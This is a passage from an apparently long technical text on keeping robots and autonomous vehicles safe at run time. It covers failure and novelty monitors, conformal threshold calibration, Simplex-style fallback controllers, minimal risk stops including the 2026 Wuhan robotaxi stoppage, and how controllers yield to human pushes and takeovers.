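The limit is 0.445 for a delay of three steps and 0.149 for ten. If engineers extend the range of delays in training from three steps to ten, the controller therefore has to make much weaker corrections. In a steady wind that pushes the car sideways by w per step, the car settles at an offset of w/g. If w is 10 centimetres, training for the longer delays raises the smallest possible offset from about 22 to 67 centimetres.

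## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and coming failures

No training set or simulator covers everything a machine will encounter, so engineers often add a runtime monitor. Most monitors reduce what they observe to a single score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The designer has to choose what to measure and where to set the threshold.

### What a monitor can measure

A neural network converts a camera image into a list of numbers called features, which are usually similar for similar scenes. A simple score is the distance between the current features e and those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance allows for how much the training data vary in each direction:

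s = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the training features and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the features typically vary by 1 in one direction and by 4 in another, a departure of 4 counts as 4 in the first direction but only as 1 in the second. Other versions average the distances to the nearest training examples. *SAFE* (2025), a study of robot arms, also tests a score that uses recorded failures:

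s = d(e, successful runs) − d(e, failed runs)

A density score measures how improbable an observation is under the training data. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train a network to turn observations from successful runs into a list Z of normally distributed numbers, and use the sum of their squares as the score. If Z has 100 entries, a familiar observation scores about 100 and rarely above 140.

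A reconstruction score is the squared error s = |x − x̂|² between an input x and the copy x̂ that a network produces after compressing it. The network has only learned to copy familiar inputs, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. In random network distillation, one network has fixed random weights and a second learns to predict its output on the training data. The score is the second network's prediction error, and a large error similarly suggests an unfamiliar input.

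An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. The training data push them towards the same answer on familiar inputs, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. However, they can agree on a wrong answer if they have all learned the same shortcut, such as changing lane whenever there are cones.

A monitor can also look for inconsistency between successive plans. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, executes eight and then plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, something may be wrong. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) add up these differences over a run:

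η = D(plan 1, plan 2) + D(plan 2, plan 3) + …

D compares only the overlapping parts. Many robot policies choose at random among several good plans, so two single plans may differ only by chance. The researchers therefore sample a batch of plans at each step and use D to measure the difference between the two batches.

### An ensemble that chooses cautiously

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble both to detect unfamiliar scenes and to choose a safer path through them. In their method, robust imitative planning, each network k gives log q_k(y | x), the logarithm of the probability density it assigns to the expert following plan y in scene x. The score for novelty is the variance of these ratings:

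u(y) = Var_k[log q_k(y | x)]

The worst-case version of the planner scores each plan by the lowest rating any network gives it, min_k log q_k(y | x), and chooses the plan with the highest score. Another version uses the average rating. A further term raises the score of plans that end near the destination.

Suppose three networks rate two plans for an unfamiliar bend:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
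|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4.0 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Slow down | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | −5 | 0.2 |

Averaging selects the first plan, although one network considers it very unlike the expert's driving. The worst-case rule selects the second.

Filos and colleagues trained planners on recordings from one CARLA town and tested them on CARNOVEL, a benchmark they built from road layouts absent from that town. The table gives the percentage of trips completed without an infraction. The best-case planner scores each plan by its highest rating from any network.

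| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Ensemble, best case | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| Ensemble, average | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

The best-case planner did no better overall than a single network, so the improvement came from how the planner used the ratings, not from the ensemble alone. On hills and roundabouts, the better cautious version led the single network by about twice the standard error. On unusual turns and in the busy town, its lead was at most about one standard error. The worst-case rule was not consistently better than averaging.

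Even the best version failed on more than half of the roundabout trips. Infractions per kilometre did not always fall, and on unusual turns the averaging planner committed about 40 per cent more than the single network, although both rates are very uncertain. A faster version that chose from 64 fixed trajectories worked as well in familiar scenes but was of no use in unfamiliar ones.

For each method, the researchers also recorded the uncertainty four seconds before each of 50 crashes. They found that the ensemble's variance helped detect coming crashes, but the single network's own probability did not. In a further version, the planner queried an expert, here CARLA's autopilot, when the variance exceeded a threshold, and learned from the answers. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but the researchers warn that learning this way is inefficient and can erase earlier skills.

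Ensembles have since become less common in robot monitoring because running several large networks takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues left them out of their comparison for this reason and because earlier work had found random network distillation more effective.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers often set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses recordings of normal operation. Suppose they have 99 successful runs and want a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of normal runs:

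1. They note the highest score in each run.
2. They sort the 99 values from smallest to largest.
3. They take the 95th smallest as the threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds this threshold at any time during a new run.

As with a disturbance bound set from measurements, a new normal run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is 5 per cent. This holds for any score, even one unrelated to danger.

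A 5 per cent target for false alarms requires at least 19 calibration runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 for each task, so the threshold was the largest of the 19 scores. Agia and colleagues had only ten calibration runs for their test on a real robot. With ten runs, even a threshold set at the largest score can only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most one in 11 normal runs, or 9 per cent.

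The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of runs the engineers might have collected. The threshold will be too high if their 19 runs happen to include an unusually high score, and too low if they don't. With 19 runs, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10 per cent is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. With 99 runs, it is 2.5 per cent.

Scores often change during a task, for example when a gripper closes. Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* therefore use a threshold that varies with time, μ(t) + h(t), where μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at time t and h(t) is a margin. They set the margin so that a successful run has a chosen probability of staying below the threshold the whole time.

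None of this guarantees that the monitor catches failures. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5 per cent of runs would meet the 5 per cent target but catch only 5 per cent of failures.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on new normal runs resembling the old ones. Xu and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. When they crumpled the towel beforehand or used one of a new colour, monitors with thresholds set on familiar runs flagged most runs, in some cases including nearly all the successful ones. The researchers note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of those alarms may have been justified. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new setting helped, but engineers will not have such runs when a machine encounters that setting unexpectedly.

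To limit missed failures as well, engineers need recordings of failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, look for a threshold that satisfies two conditions together with a chosen confidence:

false-alarm rate ≤ α and share of failures detected in time ≥ β

In the paper's experiments, the targets for false alarms and missed failures both held in every certified run, compared with 57 to 71 per cent of runs for earlier methods. The guarantee became unreliable on tasks absent from the calibration data. According to the paper's introduction, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 per cent of certified runs on these tasks, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for the earlier methods. In the abstract, the 86 per cent figure also covers missed failures.

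### Predicting failure instead of novelty

A common objection to novelty scores is that unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. Agia and colleagues found evidence of this in a simulated task in which two mobile robot arms close a box. When they changed the box's size and proportions, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. The table shows how the monitors performed in these runs, with detection times measured from the start of the run.

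| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 100% | 0% | 1.6 s |
| Variance of the policy's output | 28% | 100% | 17.3 s |
| Plan inconsistency | 99% | 93% | 14.7 s |
| GPT-4o watching video | 69% | 95% | 21.0 s |
| Sentinel (plan inconsistency and GPT-4o) | 100% | 90% | 14.3 s |

The feature-distance monitor raised an alarm in every run, usually within seconds, because the box looked different from the start. Two other feature-distance monitors also raised alarms in every successful run. But feature distance worked well in a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, because the policy tended to fail when the scene looked unfamiliar.

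Checking for plan inconsistency cannot detect a policy that consistently does the wrong thing. In runs where the robot mainly stalled or drifted off, it caught only 44 per cent of failures. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, to check whether the task is progressing. The combination caught 93 per cent of these failures, while false alarms rose by 7 per cent. On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

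Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, needs no recorded failures. Its average balanced accuracy was about 76 per cent across four simulated tasks, including hanging up a tool and passing a hammer between two arms, and about 74 per cent on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, so guessing gives 50 per cent. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever score did best in each case, which engineers would not know in advance. The density score was the most consistent. It took at most 0.04 seconds per step, whereas measuring plan inconsistency with 256 sampled plans took 1.45 seconds.

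*SAFE* trains a small network on the internal features of a vision-language-action policy, using both successful and failed runs. *SAFE* argues that a monitor should not treat a new task as a failure, because a general-purpose robot will constantly receive new tasks. On tasks absent from the monitor's training, the probability that it scored a failed run higher than a successful one was 78.0 per cent, compared with 73.9 per cent for the best distance score.

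Most of that lead comes from one of the four test settings, where *SAFE* scored 84.8 against 71.3. The lead averages less than one point over the other three, and the distance score did better in one of them. The distance score also used recorded failures, so much of the benefit may come from having examples of failure rather than from a particular network.

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shifts* that a model's uncertainty should indicate how large its error is likely to be, not merely whether the input is new. If the model handles an unfamiliar input well, its uncertainty should be low. To test a model's uncertainty estimates, they replace its predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measure how quickly the total error falls.

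Novelty scores are still useful alongside failure prediction. A monitor trained on dropped objects and missed grasps may give a low score to a kind of failure absent from its training. Its predictions also depend on how failure is defined. *SAFE* labels a run by whether the robot completed the task, so a robot that knocks over a glass but completes its task counts as a success. A novelty score needs no definition of failure, but it produces more false alarms when the policy copes well with new situations.

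### How early the alarm comes

An alarm is more useful if it comes before the failure, but many studies report only how long after the start of the run the alarm came. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. *SAFE* compares its alarms with when people judged that a run had failed, and finds that some alarms may come earlier. In its real-robot examples, however, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

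Average detection times can also mislead. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages only over the failures that a monitor detects, whereas *SAFE* counts a missed failure as if the alarm had come at the end of the run. If a monitor detects two failures out of ten, each a tenth of the way through the run, its average detection time is 10 per cent of the run by the first definition and 82 per cent by the second.

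Podolinsky and colleagues trained their monitor, VLA-TuG, to give early warnings. In recordings of failed runs, people marked the first obvious mistake or the point where progress stalled badly enough to need intervention. The researchers trained the monitor only on the steps before that point, because they reasoned that later steps show a run that has already failed rather than one about to fail. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG scored up to 30 per cent better than the best learned alternative on a combined measure of early detection. It also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, and takes less than a millisecond per step.

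*FailureSpot* (2026) assigns a failure score to each time step and compares the detected start of a failure with the true one. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends *SAFE* to conditions that have changed since training. *ReAP* (2026) predicts an action's consequences and estimates its risk before the robot carries it out.

Even an early alarm may come too late to save the attempt. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm at regular intervals, then restarted failed runs from these points many times with small random disturbances. Of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a point from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded at least half the time. When the robot could also perform a scripted recovery movement, 34 did. In the other 32 runs, neither response met that threshold at any saved point, so an earlier alarm would not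 have helped unless the robot had a better response or started again.

### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar combination

A monitor that checks each object separately would find nothing unusual about the truck carrying traffic lights that Elhafsi and colleagues described in 2023.

One method uses a language model's general knowledge to find scenes that could mislead a vehicle, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. An object detector first lists the objects in the camera image. Software inserts this list into a prompt with a description of the vehicle's task, and the language model reasons about whether anything in the scene poses this risk. It can infer that traffic lights in transport do not control traffic, without needing recordings of such trucks. However, the language model works from the detector's list, so it cannot account for an object the detector missed.

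Later methods give images directly to a vision-language model, such as the one by Adejumo and colleagues, which also takes the vehicle's action into account. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) first uses a calibrated novelty score to find anything unusual. A vision-language model then keeps only the cases that threaten the task. This addresses the objection that unusual inputs are not necessarily dangerous, but the model can also discard a real warning.

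In the Sentinel tests, GPT-4o classified every run of the box-closing task as a failure, including the successful ones, when it received a single image instead of a video. The model output only "ok" or "failure", so engineers could measure its false-alarm rate but could not adjust it with a threshold. It also took 14 seconds on average to respond. That is fast enough for detecting that a robot has stalled but too slow for avoiding a collision, since a car at 15 metres per second travels 210 metres in that time. Xu and colleagues mention a faster approach, in which a small classifier uses the numerical features that a language model computes from text.

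### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of dangerous scenes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. In a million scenes:

- 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are safe, and the monitor raises an alarm in 9,999 of them.

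Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, slightly less than 1 in 100. If each scene lasts ten seconds, the car has a false alarm about every 17 minutes and encounters a dangerous scene about every 28 hours.

When failures are rare, a monitor can raise more false alarms than real ones. Tests of robot monitors usually don't show this because they contain many failures. Sentinel's chair test had ten failures and ten successes, and the monitor caught every failure and raised one false alarm. If the robot failed only once in 1,000 runs and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, there would be about 100 false alarms for each real one.

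For half of the car's alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.0095 per cent, or one in 10,500 safe scenes. Conformal calibration could guarantee a rate that low only if it used at least that many normal scenes and future scenes resembled them.

Requiring two monitors to agree would help if their errors were independent. Two monitors with the accuracy above would then catch 90 of the 100 dangerous scenes and raise about 100 false alarms, so nearly half the alarms would be real. In practice, fog or an unusual street could easily cause errors in both at once. Sentinel instead stops the robot if either monitor raises an alarm, which catches more failures but tends to increase false alarms.

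A monitor can be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false, because a crash does far more harm than an unnecessary stop. In the example, there are about 105 false alarms for each danger detected. If the car stops at every alarm and every timely stop prevents the harm, the monitor is worthwhile when one dangerous event would do more harm than 105 unnecessary stops. The harm of each stop includes the risk that stopping in traffic will cause a crash.

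Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made such a calculation for robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. If p is the share of runs that fail, the highest worthwhile false-alarm rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × (average time cost saved per failed run) / (extra cost of a false alarm)

The average includes failures the monitor misses, and the monitor saves nothing on those. Even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately, f* was only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. One real monitor counted the steps since the arm had last moved noticeably. With a target of 5 per cent false alarms, using it cost more than never intervening. The monitors in the study passed 61 of 75 checks on accuracy and timing, but using them did not cost less than letting the robot continue in any of 15 comparisons.

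These limits are strict partly because every failed run in the study ran out of time, so stopping early saved only time. If failures broke equipment or injured someone, stopping early would save much more per failure, and f* would rise in proportion. A less disruptive response to alarms would also raise f*. A car that only slows down for a few seconds after each alarm can tolerate many more false alarms than one that stops in its lane.

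## Fallback controllers and stopping safely

After an alarm, the machine needs to do something safer, so engineers usually provide a fallback controller that is simpler and better understood than the planner it takes over from. The fallback can help only if it takes over in time and does not depend on the part that has failed.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which comes from Lui Sha, who published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001. It has a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them controls the machine (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

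In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the list's items but not change them, then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

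No such check exists for a steering command, because a computer often cannot determine whether the command is correct. The monitor therefore applies a weaker test, accepting the command only if the safe controller could still recover after the machine executes it. The safe controller must also run on time, and faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilize it.

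In aviation, this approach is called runtime assurance. *GURU* (2026) traces its use in flight control and spacecraft back to Simplex. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes how to use it to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. The approach also suits learned planners because, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

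### The latest safe moment to switch

Take again the car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second and can brake at 6 m/s² even under the worst disturbance. Its fallback controller can only brake. If v is the speed, b the deceleration and τ the delay between reaching the switching point and braking, the monitor must switch no later than at a distance of

R = v·τ + v²/(2b)

Without a delay, this distance is 18.75 metres, as in the reachability example. A delay of half a second adds 7.5 metres. The formula assumes that the car keeps a constant speed during the delay, but a faulty planner might accelerate, so the table also gives the distance if the car accelerates at 2 m/s² until the brakes act. The last column shows the speed at which the car would hit the obstacle if it kept a constant speed until braking and the engineers had ignored the delay and set the switching point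 at 18.75 metres.

| Delay | Switching distance at constant speed | Switching distance if the planner accelerates | Impact speed if engineers ignore the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 18.8 m | 18.8 m | 0 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 26.3 m | 29.1 m | 34 km/h |
| 1 s | 33.8 m | 40.1 m | 48 km/h |
| 2 s | 48.8 m | 64.1 m | 54 km/h |

With a delay of two seconds, the car hits the obstacle before it starts to brake. If its sensors first detect the obstacle at 50 metres, the monitor and the brakes have about 2.1 seconds in total to respond.

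Switching to the safe controller earlier leaves more room for delays but overrides the planner more often, including when the planner would have coped. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the planner's freedom depends on how large a region engineers can certify for the safe controller. They therefore provide several safe controllers and switch between them. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 75 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², but only about 52 metres to move 3 metres sideways with a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s². If the next lane is free, a fallback that can change lanes lets the planner keep control longer. In their tests, the design kept the system safe when they injected faults and when an imitation-trained controller was in charge.

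Like a control barrier function, the monitor cannot protect against an obstacle that the perception software misses. A second copy of the same software would probably miss it too, but different algorithms or types of sensor are less likely to fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the design to perception.

### Planning a way out before the sensor fails

Some machines cannot continue without the component that may fail. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) considers a drone that needs a neural network to find its position from camera images. If the network fails, the drone can still measure its tilt and velocity accurately, but not its position.

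The method relies on a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe using only the remaining measurements. A drone that has landed in a field, for example, no longer needs a camera to avoid obstacles. At every step, the controller does the following:

1. It plans a normal path towards the goal, using the camera's position estimate.
2. It also plans a fallback path that uses only the reliable measurements and ends in the recovery set. This path must be safe for every disturbance within a stated bound and every position error that counts as normal.
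3. It requires the first command of both plans to be the same, and executes that command.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the controller carries out the rest of the stored fallback plan. Otherwise it plans again.

The executed command belongs to both plans, so the drone is still on the fallback path when the monitor raises the alarm. It does not have to compute an escape path from a position estimate that may already be wrong. The proof holds only if the monitor raises the alarm no later than the first excessive position error and the remaining sensors stay accurate.

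In one simulation, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It flew slowly until it found a fallback path to the far side, then crossed. A comparison controller looked for an emergency landing only after the camera had failed, and crashed on the road. Both controllers had a perfect monitor, so the simulation tested only the planning.

A second simulation included a real monitor. An aircraft taxied along a runway using a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings to estimate its position. Rain, snow or darkness could make the estimates unreliable, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With a guaranteed failure probability of at most 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. However, the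 method does not allow the machine to return to normal operation after an alarm.

### Buying time for a slower decision

A single fallback is not enough if the right response depends on what has happened. A delivery drone whose landing site is on fire could land elsewhere or hover. A language model may be able to choose between these options, but not within a tenth of a second. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier method to allow for this delay. Its system, AESOP, uses a fast detector to flag unusual scenes. A slower language model then decides whether to continue and, if not, which recovery region to use.

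The controller plans one path to each available region and requires all the paths to be identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared part, usually slowing down, so it can still reach every region when the answer arrives.

In 500 simulated scenarios that allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer, AESOP always reached the region the model chose. The 2023 method, which ignores the delay, reached it in 23 per cent of cases, and a controller that planned its recovery only after detecting the danger reached it in 15 per cent.

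These figures measure whether the drone reached the chosen region, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written scene descriptions, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning selected a fallback for 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A drone following these decisions would have continued into about one in nine of the dangers, though newer models may do better.

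The guarantee also fails if the answer takes longer than K. When the researchers timed models for their real drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9, both longer than the 1.5 seconds in the simulation. The real flights used GPT-3.5 and covered only a few situations. The drone diverted when another drone occupied its landing site, and landed normally when the unfamiliar object was a keyboard on the ground. The researchers left open what the drone should do if no answer came in time.

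*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a simple fallback for a ship that uses a vision-language model to choose from numbered manoeuvres drawn on the camera image. If the model takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the ship holds its position and the software notifies the remote operations centre.

Recovery regions may also become unsafe. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) reports that AESOP sometimes planned paths close to a fire engine or to a roof where people were having a party. The paper's own system, FORTRESS, also avoids places that are dangerous because of what is there. It found a safe plan to land on a roof in more than 90 per cent of cases, and in the rest every roof was unsafe.

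*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of responses for a robot that has no acceptable action left. The robot first tries to stop safely, then to reverse to an earlier state, then to plan again with more options, and finally asks a person for help. The paper recommends reporting how often each response occurs alongside the collision rate, because a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly is not useful.

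### The minimal risk condition

For a road vehicle, the counterpart of the recovery set is the minimal risk condition, in which the vehicle is stopped. The vehicle reaches this condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the vehicle ends up stationary. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop, while stopping in a motorway lane is not usually considered safe. If a fault has stopped a car in its lane, someone should check whether it can still reach the shoulder. Moving it is also risky, because the same fault could make it swerve into a faster lane.

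The United Nations rules use a different term. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page in a database of vehicle regulations, lists a May 2026 proposal by negotiators to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table of the draft regulation on vehicle approval. A parallel proposal for the global technical regulation, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² in the corresponding table. At that rate, a car travelling at 15 m/s stops in 28 metres.

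The forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The approval regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. In a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. Manufacturers must therefore argue that their way of stopping is safe enough, and authorities must judge the argument.

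In April 2026, the engineering association SAE identified a gap in the draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, manufacturers would have to report when a vehicle failed to reach the required condition, but not when it completed a stop in an unsafe place, which the draft did not define. For example, a car that stopped as programmed in a fast lane would not have counted as a failure. The forum amended the fallback requirements before adoption, so the final text may differ on this point.

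### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Reuters reported that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries. The doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic and called the police. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles in the city, so about a tenth of the fleet had stopped.

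Police were still investigating the cause the next day. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), published on 9 July by the Chinese news site Ifeng, gives a more specific explanation. It attributes the stoppage to the cars losing communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. This is a press account, not an official finding.

The article puts the number of cars at 80 to 100, many of them on the city's ring roads, and reports several rear-end collisions. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road. The emergency button and the phone on the rear screen didn't bring effective help, and traffic police had to free the passenger. Baidu suspended the service, and most of the cars were still parked when the article appeared. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that by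 23 July China was authorising robotaxis again after a suspension of several months.

### Why a safe stop for one car can be dangerous for a hundred

A stopped car is a minor hazard on a quiet street. A driver who approaches it at 30 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 18 metres to stop. At 80 km/h, the same driver needs about 75 metres, and a bend or a lorry ahead may hide the stopped car for much of that distance. On a busy road, many more drivers also have to react in time. On an elevated road without a shoulder, passengers have nowhere safe to wait.

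A second stopped car can do more harm than the first. Suppose 4,500 vehicles an hour use three lanes, each of which can carry 2,000. If one car blocks a lane, the other two can carry 4,000, and the queue grows by 500 an hour. If another car stops beside it, the remaining lane can carry only 2,000, and the queue grows by 2,500 an hour. Rescue vehicles may then get stuck in the queue.

Passengers also wait longer when many cars stop at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has an independent fault that stops it once every 1,000 hours. On average, one car stops per hour, and five crews who need 20 minutes per car can easily cope. If a shared fault stops 100 cars at once, the crews need 6 hours and 40 minutes to deal with them all, even without traffic. Testing one car's stopping routine would not reveal this problem. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power, where the main concern about several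 systems failing together is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and engineers use different designs as a defence. In a robotaxi fleet, every car may run the same software and depend on the same cloud service.

If the press account is right, stopping immediately was also a poor response to this fault. A car's cameras and brakes still work without the cloud connection, and at 40 km/h it could have reached an exit two kilometres away in three minutes. A mandatory Chinese standard covering such failures had reached the approval stage in June 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, it requires the vehicle's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. In January, China's representative had told a UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

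A car that keeps driving without a connection cannot get remote help if it meets a scene it cannot handle, but that risk lasts only for the few minutes it takes to leave the road. If the cameras or brakes have failed, driving for those few minutes may be more dangerous than stopping immediately, so the response has to depend on which part has failed.

A stricter rule, based on the drone that waited before crossing the road, would let a car enter an elevated road only if it could still reach an exit after any single failure. A car that lost its cloud connection could usually still do this, but one that lost its main cameras would need other sensors good enough for a slow drive to the exit. Operators whose cars lack such sensors would have to keep the cars off elevated roads or accept that one will occasionally stop in a live lane.

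## People who intervene: pushes, takeovers, hand signals and remote help

In control terms, a person who pushes a robot arm or takes the steering wheel is a disturbance, just as wind is. But people usually have a reason for intervening, and a machine that merely resists them will probably need the same correction again.

### Letting the robot yield

An ordinary position controller holds an arm on its planned path and pushes back hard against anything that moves it. Hogan (1985), in *Impedance Control*, argued that controlling position alone, or force alone, is not enough for an arm that touches things. The controller should set the relation between the two, so that the arm responds to a push like a mass on a spring with a damper:

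M·ë + B·ė + K·e = F

Here F is the push, e is the arm's deviation from its planned position, and ė and ë are the velocity and acceleration of that deviation. The engineer chooses the apparent mass M, the damping B and the stiffness K.

Suppose M is 5 kilograms and K is 200 newtons per metre. A steady push of 20 newtons, about the weight of two 1-kilogram bags of sugar, moves the arm 10 centimetres. When the person lets go, damping of 63 newton-seconds per metre brings the arm back to within 1 centimetre in 0.6 seconds, without overshooting. An arm with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre would move only 1 millimetre under the same push. This difference in stiffness matters most when the arm traps someone. If the person's body holds the arm 5 centimetres from its planned position, the soft arm presses with 10 newtons and the stiff one with 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram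 person.

A soft arm is less accurate, however. If the tool weighs 1 kilogram more than modelled, the soft arm sags by 5 centimetres and the stiff one by half a millimetre. Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing a different stiffness for each direction. For example, an arm that wipes a table can be soft vertically and stiff along the surface.

Integral action and disturbance observers make a robot arm resist a person's push. Both increase the arm's force until it returns to its planned position, whether a heavy tool or a hand is pushing it away. An arm that must yield to people should therefore cancel only forces known to come from something else, such as the weight of a tool measured before anyone touched the arm.

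### Taking the wheel and giving it back

Consider again the car with the command u(k) = −0.5·x(k) − 0.1·s(k), where x is the distance from the lane centre and s is the sum of past offsets. There is no wind, and the car is in the middle of its lane. A person takes the wheel for two seconds, holds the car 30 centimetres off centre to pass a cyclist, and lets go. If the controller kept adding up the offset during those 20 steps, s is now 6 metres. The first automatic command is

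u = −0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 6 = −0.75 metres

The car overshoots the centre by a metre before it turns back. The disturbance observer described earlier fails in the same way if it assumes the car carried out the controller's commands during the takeover. With β = 0.5, its estimate of a non-existent wind grows by 7.5 centimetres per step as long as the person holds the wheel.

The simplest remedy, as with windup, is to freeze the sum while the person is driving. The car then overshoots the centre by only 8 centimetres, but the first command still moves it sideways by 15 centimetres in a single step. A smoother method, called bumpless transfer, chooses s so that the first automatic command equals the person's last one. If the person was holding the car steady, that command was zero, so s must be −1.5. The car then starts back gently, reaches the centre after about a second and overshoots by little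 more than a centimetre. As with saturated motors, the observer must also be given the movement that actually took place.

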